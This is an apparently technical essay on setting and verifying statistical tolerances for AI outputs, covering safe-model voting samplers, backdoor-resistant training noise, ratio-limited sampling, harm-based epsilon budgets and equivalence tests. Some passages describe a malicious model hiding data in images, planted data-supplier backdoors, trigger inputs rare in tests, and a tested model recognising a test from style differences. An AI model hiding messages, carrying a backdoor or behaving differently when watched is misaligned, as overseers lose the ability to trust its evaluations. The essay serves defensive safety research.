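Suppose that two of three models produce a script that wipes backups with probability one in a billion, and the third does so with probability 0.3. The algorithm draws the script in about a tenth of rounds but accepts it with probability about 10⁻⁸, so the chance of returning it is one in a billion per round. In general, the probability of returning an output from any unsafe set is at most R times the set's average probability under the s safest models. This is a multiplicative tolerance of R, and it holds for every prompt without requiring a definition of what counts as unsafe.

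The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains. If two safe models out of three share 20 per cent of their probability, it abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds. That limit is 35 per cent for 10 rounds and 1 per cent for 44, but using 44 rounds raises the tolerance to 44. With long texts, two safe models may give very different probabilities to any particular page, and the algorithm would then abstain almost every time. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be more practical for short, constrained answers such as a yes-or-no decision.

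The algorithm was tested on images with hidden messages. One of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every image it made, though the images looked normal. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned one of these images. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same image model and so agreed perfectly, while the malicious source gave all its probability to a single image. Thirty prompts are also too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent. The protection against rarer failures comes from the proof, which also shows that a response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits with R rounds, or 2.3 bits with four, although repeated calls can leak more.

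*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects to the frequent abstentions and proposes a version that always answers by returning one of the rejected candidates after R rejections. This adds a term to the risk bound equal to the probability of R rejections times the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. If each round succeeds with probability 0.1, R must be at least 197 for the probability of R rejections to fall below one in a billion. For long texts with almost no overlap, that probability stays close to 1. The fallback may be reasonable for everyday use, but it loses the multiplicative guarantee.

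### Closeness to references chosen as safe

In other cases the developer can say exactly what a safe reference would be. For example, a developer might train a model on data from ten suppliers, one of whom may have planted a backdoor. The developer can then define ten reference models, each trained without a different supplier's data. One of them is free of the planted data, even if nobody knows which. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through Data-Specific Indistinguishability* (Xiao, Yang and Suh, 2025) describes how to add just enough random noise during training to make the actual model statistically close to every reference, including the clean one. This takes much less noise than differential privacy, which requires closeness for every possible pair of neighbouring datasets rather than to a few named references.

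They track closeness with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order a. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and as the order grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. With Q as the actual model and P as a safe reference, every event A satisfies

$$Q(A)\ \le\ P(A)^{(a-1)/a}\left(\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)^{a}\right]\right)^{1/a}$$

If the Rényi divergence is 0.1 nats, an event with probability one in a billion under the reference can have a probability of up to about 3 in 100,000 under the actual model at order 2, but only about 9 in a billion at order 10. A high order therefore gives much of the protection of a multiplicative tolerance. The bound requires only the divergence from the actual model to the reference.

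Xiao and colleagues tested this by hiding a six-digit secret in the data for fine-tuning GPT-2. A model that never saw the secret would guess at least four digits correctly with probability 0.13 per cent. The guarantee limited the fine-tuned model's probability to e² times this figure plus 0.00001, or about 1 per cent, and the measured rate was 0.2 per cent. For an event with probability one in a billion, the multiplier alone would allow a rate of about seven in a billion, but the added term raises the limit to about one in 100,000. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the secret occurs many times, because each reference leaves out only one copy. With ten copies, the multiplier becomes e²⁰ and the bound gives no protection.

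Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, apply the method to synthetic text. They turn the collected documents into numerical summaries, average these in groups, add the noise, and have a language model write new text from the noisy averages. The guarantee extends to the new text because the language model never sees the original documents. None of 60 attempts to trigger a backdoor succeeded, with or without the noise. Pang and colleagues describe the benefit as a formal certificate, not an observed improvement, because a finite test can't rule out triggers that nobody tried.

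### Checking a ratio and enforcing one

An auditor with only samples can hardly confirm a multiplicative tolerance. Two distributions can be nearly identical in total variation and still have an infinite ratio on one output so rare that no sample contains it. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, prove that no finite number of samples is enough if the auditor knows nothing else about the algorithm. Even if the auditor has a full but untrusted description of the algorithm, their method needs a number of samples that grows with 1/β², where β is the probability of the rarest output. For a β of one in a billion, 1/β² is 10¹⁸. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends the impossibility result to procedures that only have to detect violations. Auditing tools such as *DP-Auditorium* (2023) often find violations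 anyway, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the tolerance holds.

A developer who can compute the probabilities can have the sampler enforce a limit on the ratio instead of measuring it. The sampler draws an output x from a new, more capable model M and accepts it with probability min(1, P(x)/M(x)), where P is a trusted model. If it rejects x, it draws from P instead. Accepted outputs contribute at most P(x) to the probability of x, and the fallback adds at most another P(x), so no event is more than twice as likely as under P. The sampler therefore meets a multiplicative tolerance of 2 for wiped backups, even if nobody has seen a wipe or written a test for one. If the new model behaves very differently from the trusted one, however, the sampler will often fall back on the trusted model.

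*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose a looser limit when the trusted model is too cautious. To estimate the new model's risk, it weights each recorded outcome of the trusted model by the ratio of the new model's probability of taking that action to the trusted model's. Choosing the loosest limit that looks safe would favour estimates that were too low by chance, so the method corrects for that choice and keeps the average risk below a level that the user sets. In designing biomolecular sequences, a moderate limit improved the results because the model wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. But a record of the trusted model's actions will almost never contain a one-in-a-billion accident, so for such events only the limit on the ratio helps.

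The limit must also apply to the whole task, because the ratios for each step multiply. A ratio of 2 per step grows to about a billion in 30 steps. To keep the total ratio at or below 2 over 500 steps, the ratio per step could be at most about 1.0014.

The sampler also requires P(x), which a developer can compute for a trusted model but not for a human engineer. If an ordinary imitator takes the engineer's place in the formula, the guarantee is relative to the imitator. If the imitator assigns a probability of one in a thousand to wiping the backups in some unfamiliar situation, the guarantee would allow two in a thousand, regardless of what the engineer would have done.

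## How should epsilon be chosen for a given safety claim?

A chat service with 100 million conversations a day could meet a tolerance of 0.01 and still cause a million more harmful conversations a day than its reference would have caused. With a tolerance of one in a billion, it could cause at most 37 more a year. Whether either increase is acceptable depends on the harm, so anyone choosing epsilon has to consider the harm first.

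### Working backwards from harm

Decide how many harmful events, B, are acceptable over a fixed period, and divide by the number of uses in that period, N. This gives a budget per use. The reference already causes some harm, so subtract its rate, p. Then subtract an allowance, e, for known errors that the comparison between P and Q does not cover. What remains is the tolerance for the harm test H:

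$$\varepsilon_H=\frac{B}{N}-p_H-e_H$$

A generator that meets this tolerance stays within the budget, by the transfer inequality. The allowance e covers harm that H fails to detect and changes in how people use the service after the tester collects the samples. If the formula gives zero or less, either the reference is too harmful or the known errors are too large, and no choice of epsilon can fix that.

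A group that accounts for a share m of conversations gets a tolerance of m times ε_H, which limits the rise in its own harm rate to ε_H. The group tolerances add up to ε_H, so a generator that meets all of them also meets the overall tolerance. If a group already suffers more harm than others under the reference, its tolerance should be calculated by subtracting its own reference harm rate, not the overall one.

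When test conversations stand in for deployment, the harm rate measured in them replaces p. Because the number of tests is limited, it is careful to use the upper end of that rate's confidence interval.

### Two harms, two tolerances

Suppose the service replaces its current model with a cheaper one trained to imitate it. P is the distribution of the current model's conversations, and Q is the distribution of the cheaper model's. The company will tolerate a rude reply in one of every 10,000 conversations and one incident a year in which the model wipes a customer's backups.

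| | Rude reply | Wiped backups |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted number, B | 10,000 a day | 1 a year |
| Conversations in that period, N | 100 million | 36.5 billion |
| Budget per conversation | 10 in 100,000 | 2.7 in 100 billion |
| Current model's rate, p | 4 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Allowance for other errors, e | 3 in 100,000 | 1.3 in 100 billion |
| Tolerance, ε | 3 in 100,000 | 1.4 in 100 billion |
| Share for a language with 5% of conversations | 1.5 in a million | 7 in 10 trillion |

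The zero in the last column is an optimistic assumption. If the current model wiped backups in one conversation in ten billion, it would do so three or four times a year, and even a perfect copy would exceed the budget. The budget of one accident a year is an average. If accidents happen independently, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. To keep that chance at 1 per cent, a company has to divide the budget by a hundred.

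The two tolerances differ by a factor of about two million, so each harm needs its own epsilon. Using the tolerance for rude replies for both harms would allow 3,000 wiped backups a day. Using the one for wiped backups would allow only about one extra rude reply every two years, a limit that is needlessly strict and that nobody could verify.

Giving each harm test its own tolerance is clearer than limiting an average severity score. A company could get such a single number by scoring wiped backups as 1 and a rude reply as 0.00000027, but choosing those scores amounts to setting a separate limit for each harm. The average also lets a fall in rudeness offset a second loss of backups. A discriminator that detects only a difference in style needs no tolerance in this example, because the difference harms nobody. It might need one if the samples were test conversations, because the tested model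 could use the difference to recognise a test.

A tolerance of 1.4 in 100 billion is far too small to confirm by sampling, but the company can raise it by changing how it deploys the model. If only one conversation in 100,000 gives the model access to backups, N falls to 365,000 a year, and the budget rises to 2.7 per million of those conversations. If a person then has to approve every deletion and catches 999 out of 1,000 bad ones, the model can attempt a wipe in up to 2.7 of every thousand of those conversations without exceeding the budget, and an ordinary test can check a rate of that size. This requires the person to be as good at catching the new model's mistakes as the old one's, which the company would have to test separately.

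### Cryptography

Cryptographers work with some of the smallest tolerances in regular use, and they quote each one together with how much computation the attacker can do. A cipher has 128-bit security if the best attack needs about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) operations. An attacker who can perform t operations then has an advantage of at most about t/2^128. For an attacker who tries a billion billion keys per second for a year, that is about one in ten trillion. Epsilon therefore depends on how many operations the discriminator can perform.

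A threshold based on what an adversary can do today can go out of date. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977 with a 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. An epsilon for generated samples has the same problem when the discriminator is the model being tested, because each new model may be a stronger discriminator than the last.

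The cryptographic precedent is also harder to follow because a generator has no easy way to widen its safety margin. Each extra bit of key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user, so cryptographers can use a wide margin. For a generator, halving epsilon quadruples the limit on the simulator's size under the regularity lemma. Cryptographers infer the figure of one in ten trillion from the cipher's construction and from decades of failed attacks, not from sampling. A developer who needs a tolerance of one in 100 billion will also need that kind of argument, such as a limit built into the sampler.

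### Bioequivalence

Before approving a generic drug, regulators check that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original does. The usual rule requires the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages to lie between 80 and 125 per cent. The limits are reciprocals, so it doesn't matter which drug is the numerator. Regulators chose them because they judged that a difference of about 20 per cent in exposure rarely matters to patients.

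That argument is based on harm, but regulators applied it to nearly all drugs at once, and it is wrong for some of them. Transplant patients take tacrolimus to prevent organ rejection, and its effective dose is close to its toxic dose, so European regulators narrowed its range for total exposure to 90 to 111 per cent. The standard range also limits only averages, so it can miss a minority of patients who absorb the two products differently. A company repeats both mistakes if it applies one epsilon to every harm and every group of users.

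### Non-inferiority trials

When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical. Researchers can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The US FDA's guidance on these trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), distinguishes two margins. M1 is the existing drug's whole effect compared with placebo, estimated from earlier trials. If the new drug might be worse by more than M1, it might not work at all. M2 is the largest loss of effect that is clinically acceptable, and is usually smaller than M1.

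Reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, was compared with the older drug streptokinase. In trials against placebo, streptokinase had lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points, which became M1. M2 was set at half of M1, 1.05 points or about ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients, based on a clinical judgement that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in mortality that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

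This is the closest of the four precedents to the backward derivation. A critic can dispute the 2.1 points, the half or the ten deaths separately. But mortality among heart attack patients on placebo had been falling, so streptokinase could no longer be expected to reduce mortality by 2.1 points. For later clot-dissolving drugs, the FDA used ratios, which seemed more stable. The comparator for tenecteplase cut mortality by at least 22 per cent, and tenecteplase had to cut it by at least 11 per cent. Its mortality could therefore be at most 0.89/0.78, or 1.14, times the comparator's. The trial's upper limit for this ratio was 1.104, which was within the bound. Tolerances for generated samples need similar updates, because both the number of uses and the reference's harm rate change.

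The weakest step is the choice of one half. The FDA explains that a stricter margin, even where it would make clinical sense, would usually make heart trials too large to carry out. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the drug industry found the definition of M2 vague and subjective. Some subjectivity is unavoidable, since somebody has to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Half of a very large benefit may be far too much to lose, and under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a fraction is not a clinical justification unless the sponsor explains what the loss would mean for patients.

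The two regulators also treat compensating advantages differently. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with advantages such as fewer serious side effects. The European draft does not allow a wider margin at the planning stage for advantages the sponsor only assumes. The regulator would weigh those advantages after the trial has demonstrated them. The European position seems better suited to generated samples. A developer may argue that a cheaper model deserves a looser tolerance because it will help more people, but that benefit should be considered in the final decision, where others can weigh it against the harm.

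Careless measurement in a non-inferiority trial makes the two drugs look more alike, so a badly run trial is more likely to pass an inferior drug. Regulators therefore ask for evidence that the trial could have detected a difference. A weak discriminator likewise makes a poor generator more likely to pass. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, ELIZA provided the equivalent evidence by showing that the judges could tell a simple chatbot from a person.

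The other problem is drift when each new model is compared only with the one before. If a company replaces its model five times and each model's rate of rude replies is within 0.00003 of its predecessor's, the last model's rate may be 0.00015 above the original reference, which exceeds the budget of 0.0001. Comparing every new model with the original reference avoids this.

### Differential privacy

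Differential privacy limits the effect of one person's record to a factor of e^ε, which is 2.7 when epsilon is 1 but nearly 1,100 when it is 7. *Ted is writing things*, a blog on privacy research, calculates that at an epsilon of 7, an attacker who starts with a 10 per cent suspicion about someone could become more than 99 per cent certain.

In draft guidelines, the US standards institute NIST (2023) described an epsilon of 1 or less as a conservative setting that gives strong privacy in most cases. It also noted that many deployments used values between 1 and 20, that the higher values in this range don't always protect privacy in practice, and that how to set epsilon was still an open research question. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the final version, which NIST presents as a way for organisations to think more consistently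 about privacy claims, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody can re-identify a person in the data.

The values are large because the noise that differential privacy adds reduces accuracy. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, reports that the best image classifiers reach about 90 per cent accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, compared with 39.2 per cent for a fully private one with an epsilon of 8. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that values vary more widely in industry than in academic research, that the reasons given for them conflict, and that companies disclose too little about their settings. OpenDP, in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), announced a public register where organisations can describe their deployments and see what others chose. The register makes unusual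 values easier to spot, but it could also lead organisations to adopt common values just because others use them.

Cyffers argues that people blame epsilon for the difficulty of judging privacy risks in context. One of her examples is randomised response, a survey method in which people sometimes answer at random to protect their privacy. In a 1965 version, two coin flips made people give their true yes-or-no answer 75 per cent of the time, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1.1. If people instead chose among 3,790 emoji, the same epsilon would produce the true answer only 0.08 per cent of the time, and reaching 75 per cent would take an epsilon of 9.3. This is a convincing defence of the definition, but it doesn't justify any particular large value, so an organisation that uses 9.3 still has to show what an attacker could learn from its own data.

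Pressure to report a small epsilon can lead to misleading figures. Cyffers describes researchers who train a model first on public data, which doesn't count towards epsilon, and then briefly on private data. The public data sometimes overlap with the private data, so the reported epsilon is too low. Testers of a generator could also understate their epsilon by leaving the best discriminator out of the class.

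Changing the unit that epsilon applies to has a similar effect. NIST gives the example of a customer who buys 610 of the 632 lattes a coffee stand sells in a month. An epsilon that applies to single purchases protects each purchase but may still reveal the customer's habit. Similarly, a per-message tolerance can hide harm that builds up over a conversation.

### Poor reasons for a threshold

People may choose an epsilon of 0.05 or 0.01 because others have used it. Convention makes studies comparable and stops developers from picking whatever value suits them. But a conventional value was chosen for a different harm and a different number of uses. The European Medicines Agency held in its earlier guideline on margins that no single rule could cover every clinical situation.

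One way to check a conventional tolerance is to see whether it would reject a generator known to be bad. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) compared prediction models trained on synthetic records with models trained on real ones. For a dataset of online shoppers, the tolerance for the difference in prediction error was 0.075. A deliberately bad generator, which destroyed every relationship between the columns, had an estimated difference of only 0.049. The original analysis rejected it only because the uncertainty was large, and a more precise analysis of the same data would have let it pass.

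The threshold also shouldn't be set at whatever the generator reaches, because that doesn't show what users can safely tolerate. A developer may still reasonably want to know what is achievable, since a tolerance below the noise floor would fail even a perfect generator. Under the European draft, a sponsor whose feasible trial can't rule out a harmful difference should admit that it can't show what it set out to show, instead of inventing a margin it can meet. A developer in that position can restrict the model's access, add a safeguard or make a weaker claim.

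A threshold picked after seeing the data is worse still, because any generator will pass a threshold set just above its own result. The European draft strongly discourages such margins, since it is hard to prove that the results didn't influence them. Fixing the rule in advance helps, but its details can still decide the outcome. Opoku and Banahene wrote down their rule before opening the test data, yet they acknowledge that one simple generator passed only because the rule rounded tolerances up to the next multiple of 0.005.

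### A threshold or a measured gap?

Fixing epsilon in advance makes it harder to loosen the threshold to justify using the generated samples. A company with a deadline will find reasons to accept a slightly larger gap than it had planned. The European draft requires confidence intervals in every report, but usually bases the conclusion on the margin set beforehand. Otherwise, a sponsor could in effect test smaller and smaller margins until one failed, then claim the smallest that passed. In trials with several outcomes, this can raise the rate of false conclusions.

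Reporting only a pass or fail hides how close the result was to the tolerance and why a generator failed. Opoku and Banahene trained the same generator three times on records from a gamma-ray telescope, changing only the random seed. The upper limits on the gap were 0.0195, 0.0212 and 0.0242, so with a tolerance of 0.02 the first passed and the other two failed. In another case, the best of the learned generators missed the tolerance by 0.0003. Opoku and Banahene also point out that a generator can fail because the gap is large or because there is too little data. Developers need to know which, because more data would help only in the second case.

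A pass can be misleading too. Under the reteplase margin of 1.05 points, a drug would pass if the interval for its increase in mortality ran from 0.2 to 0.9 points, even though the trial had shown it to be worse. Readers would see this only if the interval were reported with the verdict. The FDA doesn't apply both margins equally strictly. It may accept a drug when the trial ruled out a loss of 52 per cent of the older drug's effect instead of the planned 50, but it would rarely accept one that might have no effect at all.

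The same distinction would work for generated samples. The limit for wiped backups should be firm, because a single extra accident matters and the harm may be permanent. The limit for rude replies can allow some judgement when the measured gap is slightly over it. In both cases the developer should fix the tolerance beforehand and publish the gap with its interval, whether or not the gap is within the tolerance. If the service later grows to 200 million conversations a day, the allowed rate of wiped backups per conversation halves, and readers can use the published gap to check whether it is still within the limit.

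## How much data does it take to show that the gap is within epsilon?

A near-chance score on a small test doesn't show that generated conversations are indistinguishable from real ones. Suppose a tester trains a classifier on real and generated conversations, then tries it on 100 new ones, half of them real, and it gets 53 right. Guessing could easily produce that score, but if the classifier's true accuracy were 55 per cent, an advantage of 0.10, a test this small would miss the difference about three times in four.

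A standard test assumes that P and Q are equal and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. When they don't, people often say that they accept equality, which encourages the mistake of treating a failure to reject as evidence that P and Q are equal. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) note in a footnote to *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that they write "accept" to mean "fail to reject". The procedure in Livni and Mansour's *Graph-Based Discriminators* likewise returns "equivalent" whenever it finds no discriminator that works. Nearly every generator passes this kind of test on a small sample, and all of them fail on a large enough one because none is perfect.

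### Equivalence tests

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the gap is larger than the tolerance, ε. The tester fixes ε, computes a confidence interval for the gap, and concludes that the two sources are close enough only if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. With a tolerance of 0.10, this test and a standard test for a difference can lead to opposite conclusions.

| Correct answers | Advantage, with 95% interval | Test for any difference | Equivalence test |
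|---|---|---|---|
| 53 of 100 | 0.06 (−0.14 to 0.26) | None found | Undecided |
| 5,300 of 10,000 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.08) | Difference found | Within tolerance |
| 5,700 of 10,000 | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.16) | Difference found | Exceeds tolerance |

If the confidence interval for the gap includes values both inside and outside the tolerance, the data don't show whether the gap is within epsilon. A 90 per cent interval is enough to keep the risk of a wrong pass at 5 per cent, because a gap that is too large can lie beyond only one end of the permitted range. This is why the rule for generic drugs uses 90 per cent intervals.

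### What a trained classifier can show

The tester in the example ran a classifier two-sample test. In the version that Lopez-Paz and Oquab analyse, the tester labels each sample as real or generated, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If P and Q are equal, the accuracy on m held-out samples should be close to one half, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√m). For a classifier whose true advantage is a, the chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level is about

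$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\sqrt m-1.645}{\sqrt{1-a^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an advantage of 0.10, this gives 26 per cent with 100 held-out samples and 94 per cent with 1,000. To detect an advantage of 0.02 four times in five takes about 15,500.

Even a precise result applies only to the classifier that the tester trained. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared several tests on conference papers about Bayesian inference and about deep learning, with 216 held-out examples. Their neural-network classifier detected the difference in every trial, while one of the other methods did so in only 3.4 per cent of trials. Because one test can miss a difference that another detects, the interval from 0.04 to 0.08 in the table shows that the total variation distance is at least 0.04 but sets no upper limit on it.

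A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer samples for measuring its accuracy. Trying many classifiers on the same held-out samples also inflates the best one's measured advantage. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 unrelated classifiers, each of which outputs 1 about half the time, on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples. The best will appear to have an advantage of about 0.08, the noise floor of this procedure, even if the generator is perfect. The tester can avoid this inflation by choosing the best classifier on one set of samples and measuring its advantage on another, but the result is again only a lower bound on the largest advantage in the class.

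### The cost of one test, a class of tests and every test

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the length of the stored list earlier, also gives the cost of estimating a single rate. To be within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − α takes

$$m=\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, or about 18,400 for an epsilon of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence. An advantage is the difference between two rates, and both estimates contain error. Estimating the difference to within 0.01 takes ln(2/α)/ε², or about 37,000 samples from each source.

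Passing an equivalence test takes more samples, because the whole confidence interval has to fit within the tolerance, and a larger true gap leaves less room for it. With a perfect generator, passing at a tolerance of 0.01 is reasonably certain with about 148,000 samples from each source. If the true gap is 0.005, half the tolerance, the number rises to about 590,000.

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for rates near 50 per cent, where estimates vary most, so it gives a much larger sample size than necessary when harms are rare. In the chat service example, the tolerance for rude replies was 3 in 100,000 and the current model's rate was 4 in 100,000. If the cheaper model has the same rate, about 760,000 conversations from each model give it a 90 per cent chance of passing. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number is more than 3 billion. Even the smaller sample takes a lot of work, since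 a person or a program has to check every reply for rudeness. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million samples.

For a finite class of N discriminators, dividing α equally among them means that estimating every advantage to within ε takes ln(2N/α)/ε² samples from each source. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, a million discriminators need about 175,000 samples from each source, less than five times as many as one discriminator needs. For an infinite class, the number of samples depends instead on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of samples that the class can label in every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Livni and Mansour show that the number needed is proportional to d/ε². Linear tests on 1,000 numerical features have a VC dimension of about 1,000, so an ε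 of 0.01 takes on the order of 10 million samples.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Samples when ε = 0.01 | Samples when ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One rate is known to within ε | 18,400 | 1.8 million |
| One advantage is known to within ε | 37,000 from each source | 3.7 million from each source |
| A million advantages are known to within ε | 175,000 from each source | 17.5 million from each source |
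| The same for a class of VC dimension 1,000, ignoring constants | 10 million | 1 billion |
| A harm that never occurred has a rate below ε | 300 | 3,000 |

With enough data, a tester can accurately estimate the advantage of any discriminator in the class, but still has to find the one with the largest advantage. If the discriminators are neural networks, training isn't guaranteed to find the best one, so the estimated gap might be too low even with 10 billion samples.

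Discriminators can add to the amount of data required, which is a good reason to leave them out of the class if the differences they detect don't matter. Hu and colleagues studied how many samples it takes to learn a predictor that passes a given class of tests. They describe two equally rich classes that test different halves of the inputs. All the candidate predictors agree on one half, so the class that tests only that half takes no data to satisfy. Satisfying the other class requires learning the predictor accurately on its half. A developer short of data can therefore do better by aiming for a small epsilon on serious errors than a moderate one on all errors.

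Now drop all limits on the class, so that the claim is about total variation distance. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, determine how many samples it takes to tell whether two unknown distributions are within ε₁ of each other or at least ε₂ apart. With n possible outcomes and an ε₂ above n^(−1/4), and ignoring constants, the number is at least

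$$\Big(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon_2^4}\Big)^{1/3}+\frac{n}{\ln n}\,\max(\rho,\rho^2),\qquad \rho=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2}$$

The second term disappears when ε₁ is zero, meaning the test only has to accept exact matches. For example, conversations that vary in 36 yes-or-no features have about 69 billion possibilities. With ε₂ at 0.10, the test needs on the order of 360 million samples if ε₁ is zero. If ε₁ is 0.05, so that the test also has to accept a distance of 0.05, it needs about 69 billion samples, roughly the number of possible conversations.

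A test for exact equality can count coincidences, such as how often the same conversation appears in both sets. These counts are not enough when the test has to accept small differences, because a permitted difference in a few common conversations can change them as much as a forbidden difference spread over many rare ones. The tester then has to learn nearly every conversation's probability separately. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) finds that the same barrier, about n/log n samples for n possible conversations, applies if the permitted difference is a small KL divergence. For real text, n is so large that no one could collect enough data to confirm a tolerance against every discriminator.

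### Clean records

The last row of the table is much cheaper because it concerns a harm that didn't occur in any sample. If the harm has a rate of ε, the chance that m independent samples contain none is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). To keep this chance below η, the tester needs

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

clean samples. With η at 5 per cent, a claim of one in 1,000 takes 2,996 samples and a claim of one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure raises the latter figure to 4.7 million. If the developer then fixes the fault, the count has to start again, because the changed model is a new distribution.

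The tolerance for wiped backups was 1.4 in 100 billion. Confirming it would take 214 billion clean conversations, nearly six years of the service's traffic. With restricted access and human approval of deletions, the permitted rate of attempts was 2.7 per thousand, which about 1,100 clean conversations with access are enough to confirm.

A model can have a nonzero failure rate even when a sample contains no failures, as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out. Its main example is a language model fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret tokens in constant time, so that the timing reveals nothing about them. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failures, but the failure rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, which may be far too high for code that protects secrets.

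### A locked audit

Opoku and Banahene designed AuditLock for organisations that want to release synthetic records in place of confidential ones. Before anyone opens a protected set of real records, the organisation fixes the synthetic tables, the analyses and a tolerance for each analysis. The audit then uses the protected set to compare the errors of two prediction models, one trained on the synthetic table and one on real records. A table passes if the estimated gap plus the half-width of its interval is within the tolerance. With m protected records and K comparisons, and gaps scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of

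$$h=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\alpha)}{m}}$$

With 16,000 records and one comparison, h is 0.0215, so every generator, even a perfect one, would fail a tolerance of 0.02. Opoku and Banahene simulated a perfect generator by treating a second sample of real records as if it were synthetic. The smallest tolerance it could meet nine times in ten was 0.025. Intervals that account for how much the gaps vary reduced this to between 0.006 and 0.007, because the two prediction models agree on most records and the gaps therefore vary little. A developer can run this simulation before the audit, without using the protected data, to check whether a proposed tolerance is attainable.

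The opposite danger is a tolerance so loose that anything passes. AuditLock therefore includes a negative control, the deliberately bad generator from the online shoppers example. This generator can fail just because its interval is wide, so Opoku and Banahene now require its whole interval to lie beyond the tolerance. The earlier audits of census records met this standard on the main prediction test, but none of the five audits of other public datasets did.

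The intervals assume independent samples. In one simulation, 10,000 records came in 50 blocks of 200, and every record in a block had the same gap. Treating the records as independent gave 95 per cent intervals that contained the true gap only 10 per cent of the time. Averaging each block first fixed this. Messages from the same conversation are related too, so 10,000 messages from 50 conversations may carry little more information than 50 independent samples.

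Reusing the protected records also invalidates the result. Suppose a developer knows which people are in an audit of 400 records but not their outcomes, and can submit analyses and see the average results. The developer could recover every outcome exactly after about 220 to 240 precise answers. A generator or prediction model could memorise those outcomes and pass the audit even if it was useless for anyone else. Lightly rounding the answers barely slowed this attack, but heavy rounding or added noise stopped it. Opoku and Banahene recommend capping the number of queries and treating an audit set as used up after about half as many precise answers as it has records. A team that keeps adjusting a conversation generator until it passes on the same real conversations faces a milder form of this problem.

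Two rounds of audits followed these rules. The learned generators were two types of neural network, each trained with three random seeds. One of the two simpler generators was a Gaussian copula, which copies each column's distribution and the correlations between columns. The other draws each column separately, given the outcome to be predicted.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Census records from two states, telescope records | Census records from two other states, two prediction methods |
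| Tolerance | 0.02 | 0.010 and 0.015 |
| Perfect generator passed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Negative control shown to exceed the tolerance | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Gaussian copula passed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Second simple generator passed | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Learned generators passed | 1 of 18 fits | 0 of 12 tables |

A tester who looked only at the estimated gaps, not their intervals, would have passed seven of the 18 learned fits in the first round. Six of those seven estimates were too uncertain to rule out a gap above the tolerance.

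These results are weak evidence about learned generators in general. The networks used default settings and 4,000 training rows, and both types passed with 16,000 rows in a less strict follow-up on different data. The perfect generator and the negative control were almost certain to behave as required because of how the tolerances were set. The audit compares each synthetic table with a prediction model trained on the same real rows, so a generator that copied those rows would pass. The locking rules are more useful than the pass counts. Even a carefully planned audit depends on correct software, and an error in an earlier version of AuditLock made some intervals too narrow. On simulated coin tosses, those intervals missed the true value 18.6 per cent of the time, when the limit should have been 5 per cent.

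### Triggers that are rare in tests

All the sample sizes so far assume that the tester can draw samples from the distribution the claim is about. A developer testing a model before release usually has only test inputs. Srivastava considers a model that behaves differently when its input contains some trigger, which appears in a share t of tests and a larger share δ of deployment. Let L be the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger. For any method of estimating deployment harm from m random tests, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

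$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-t)^m$$

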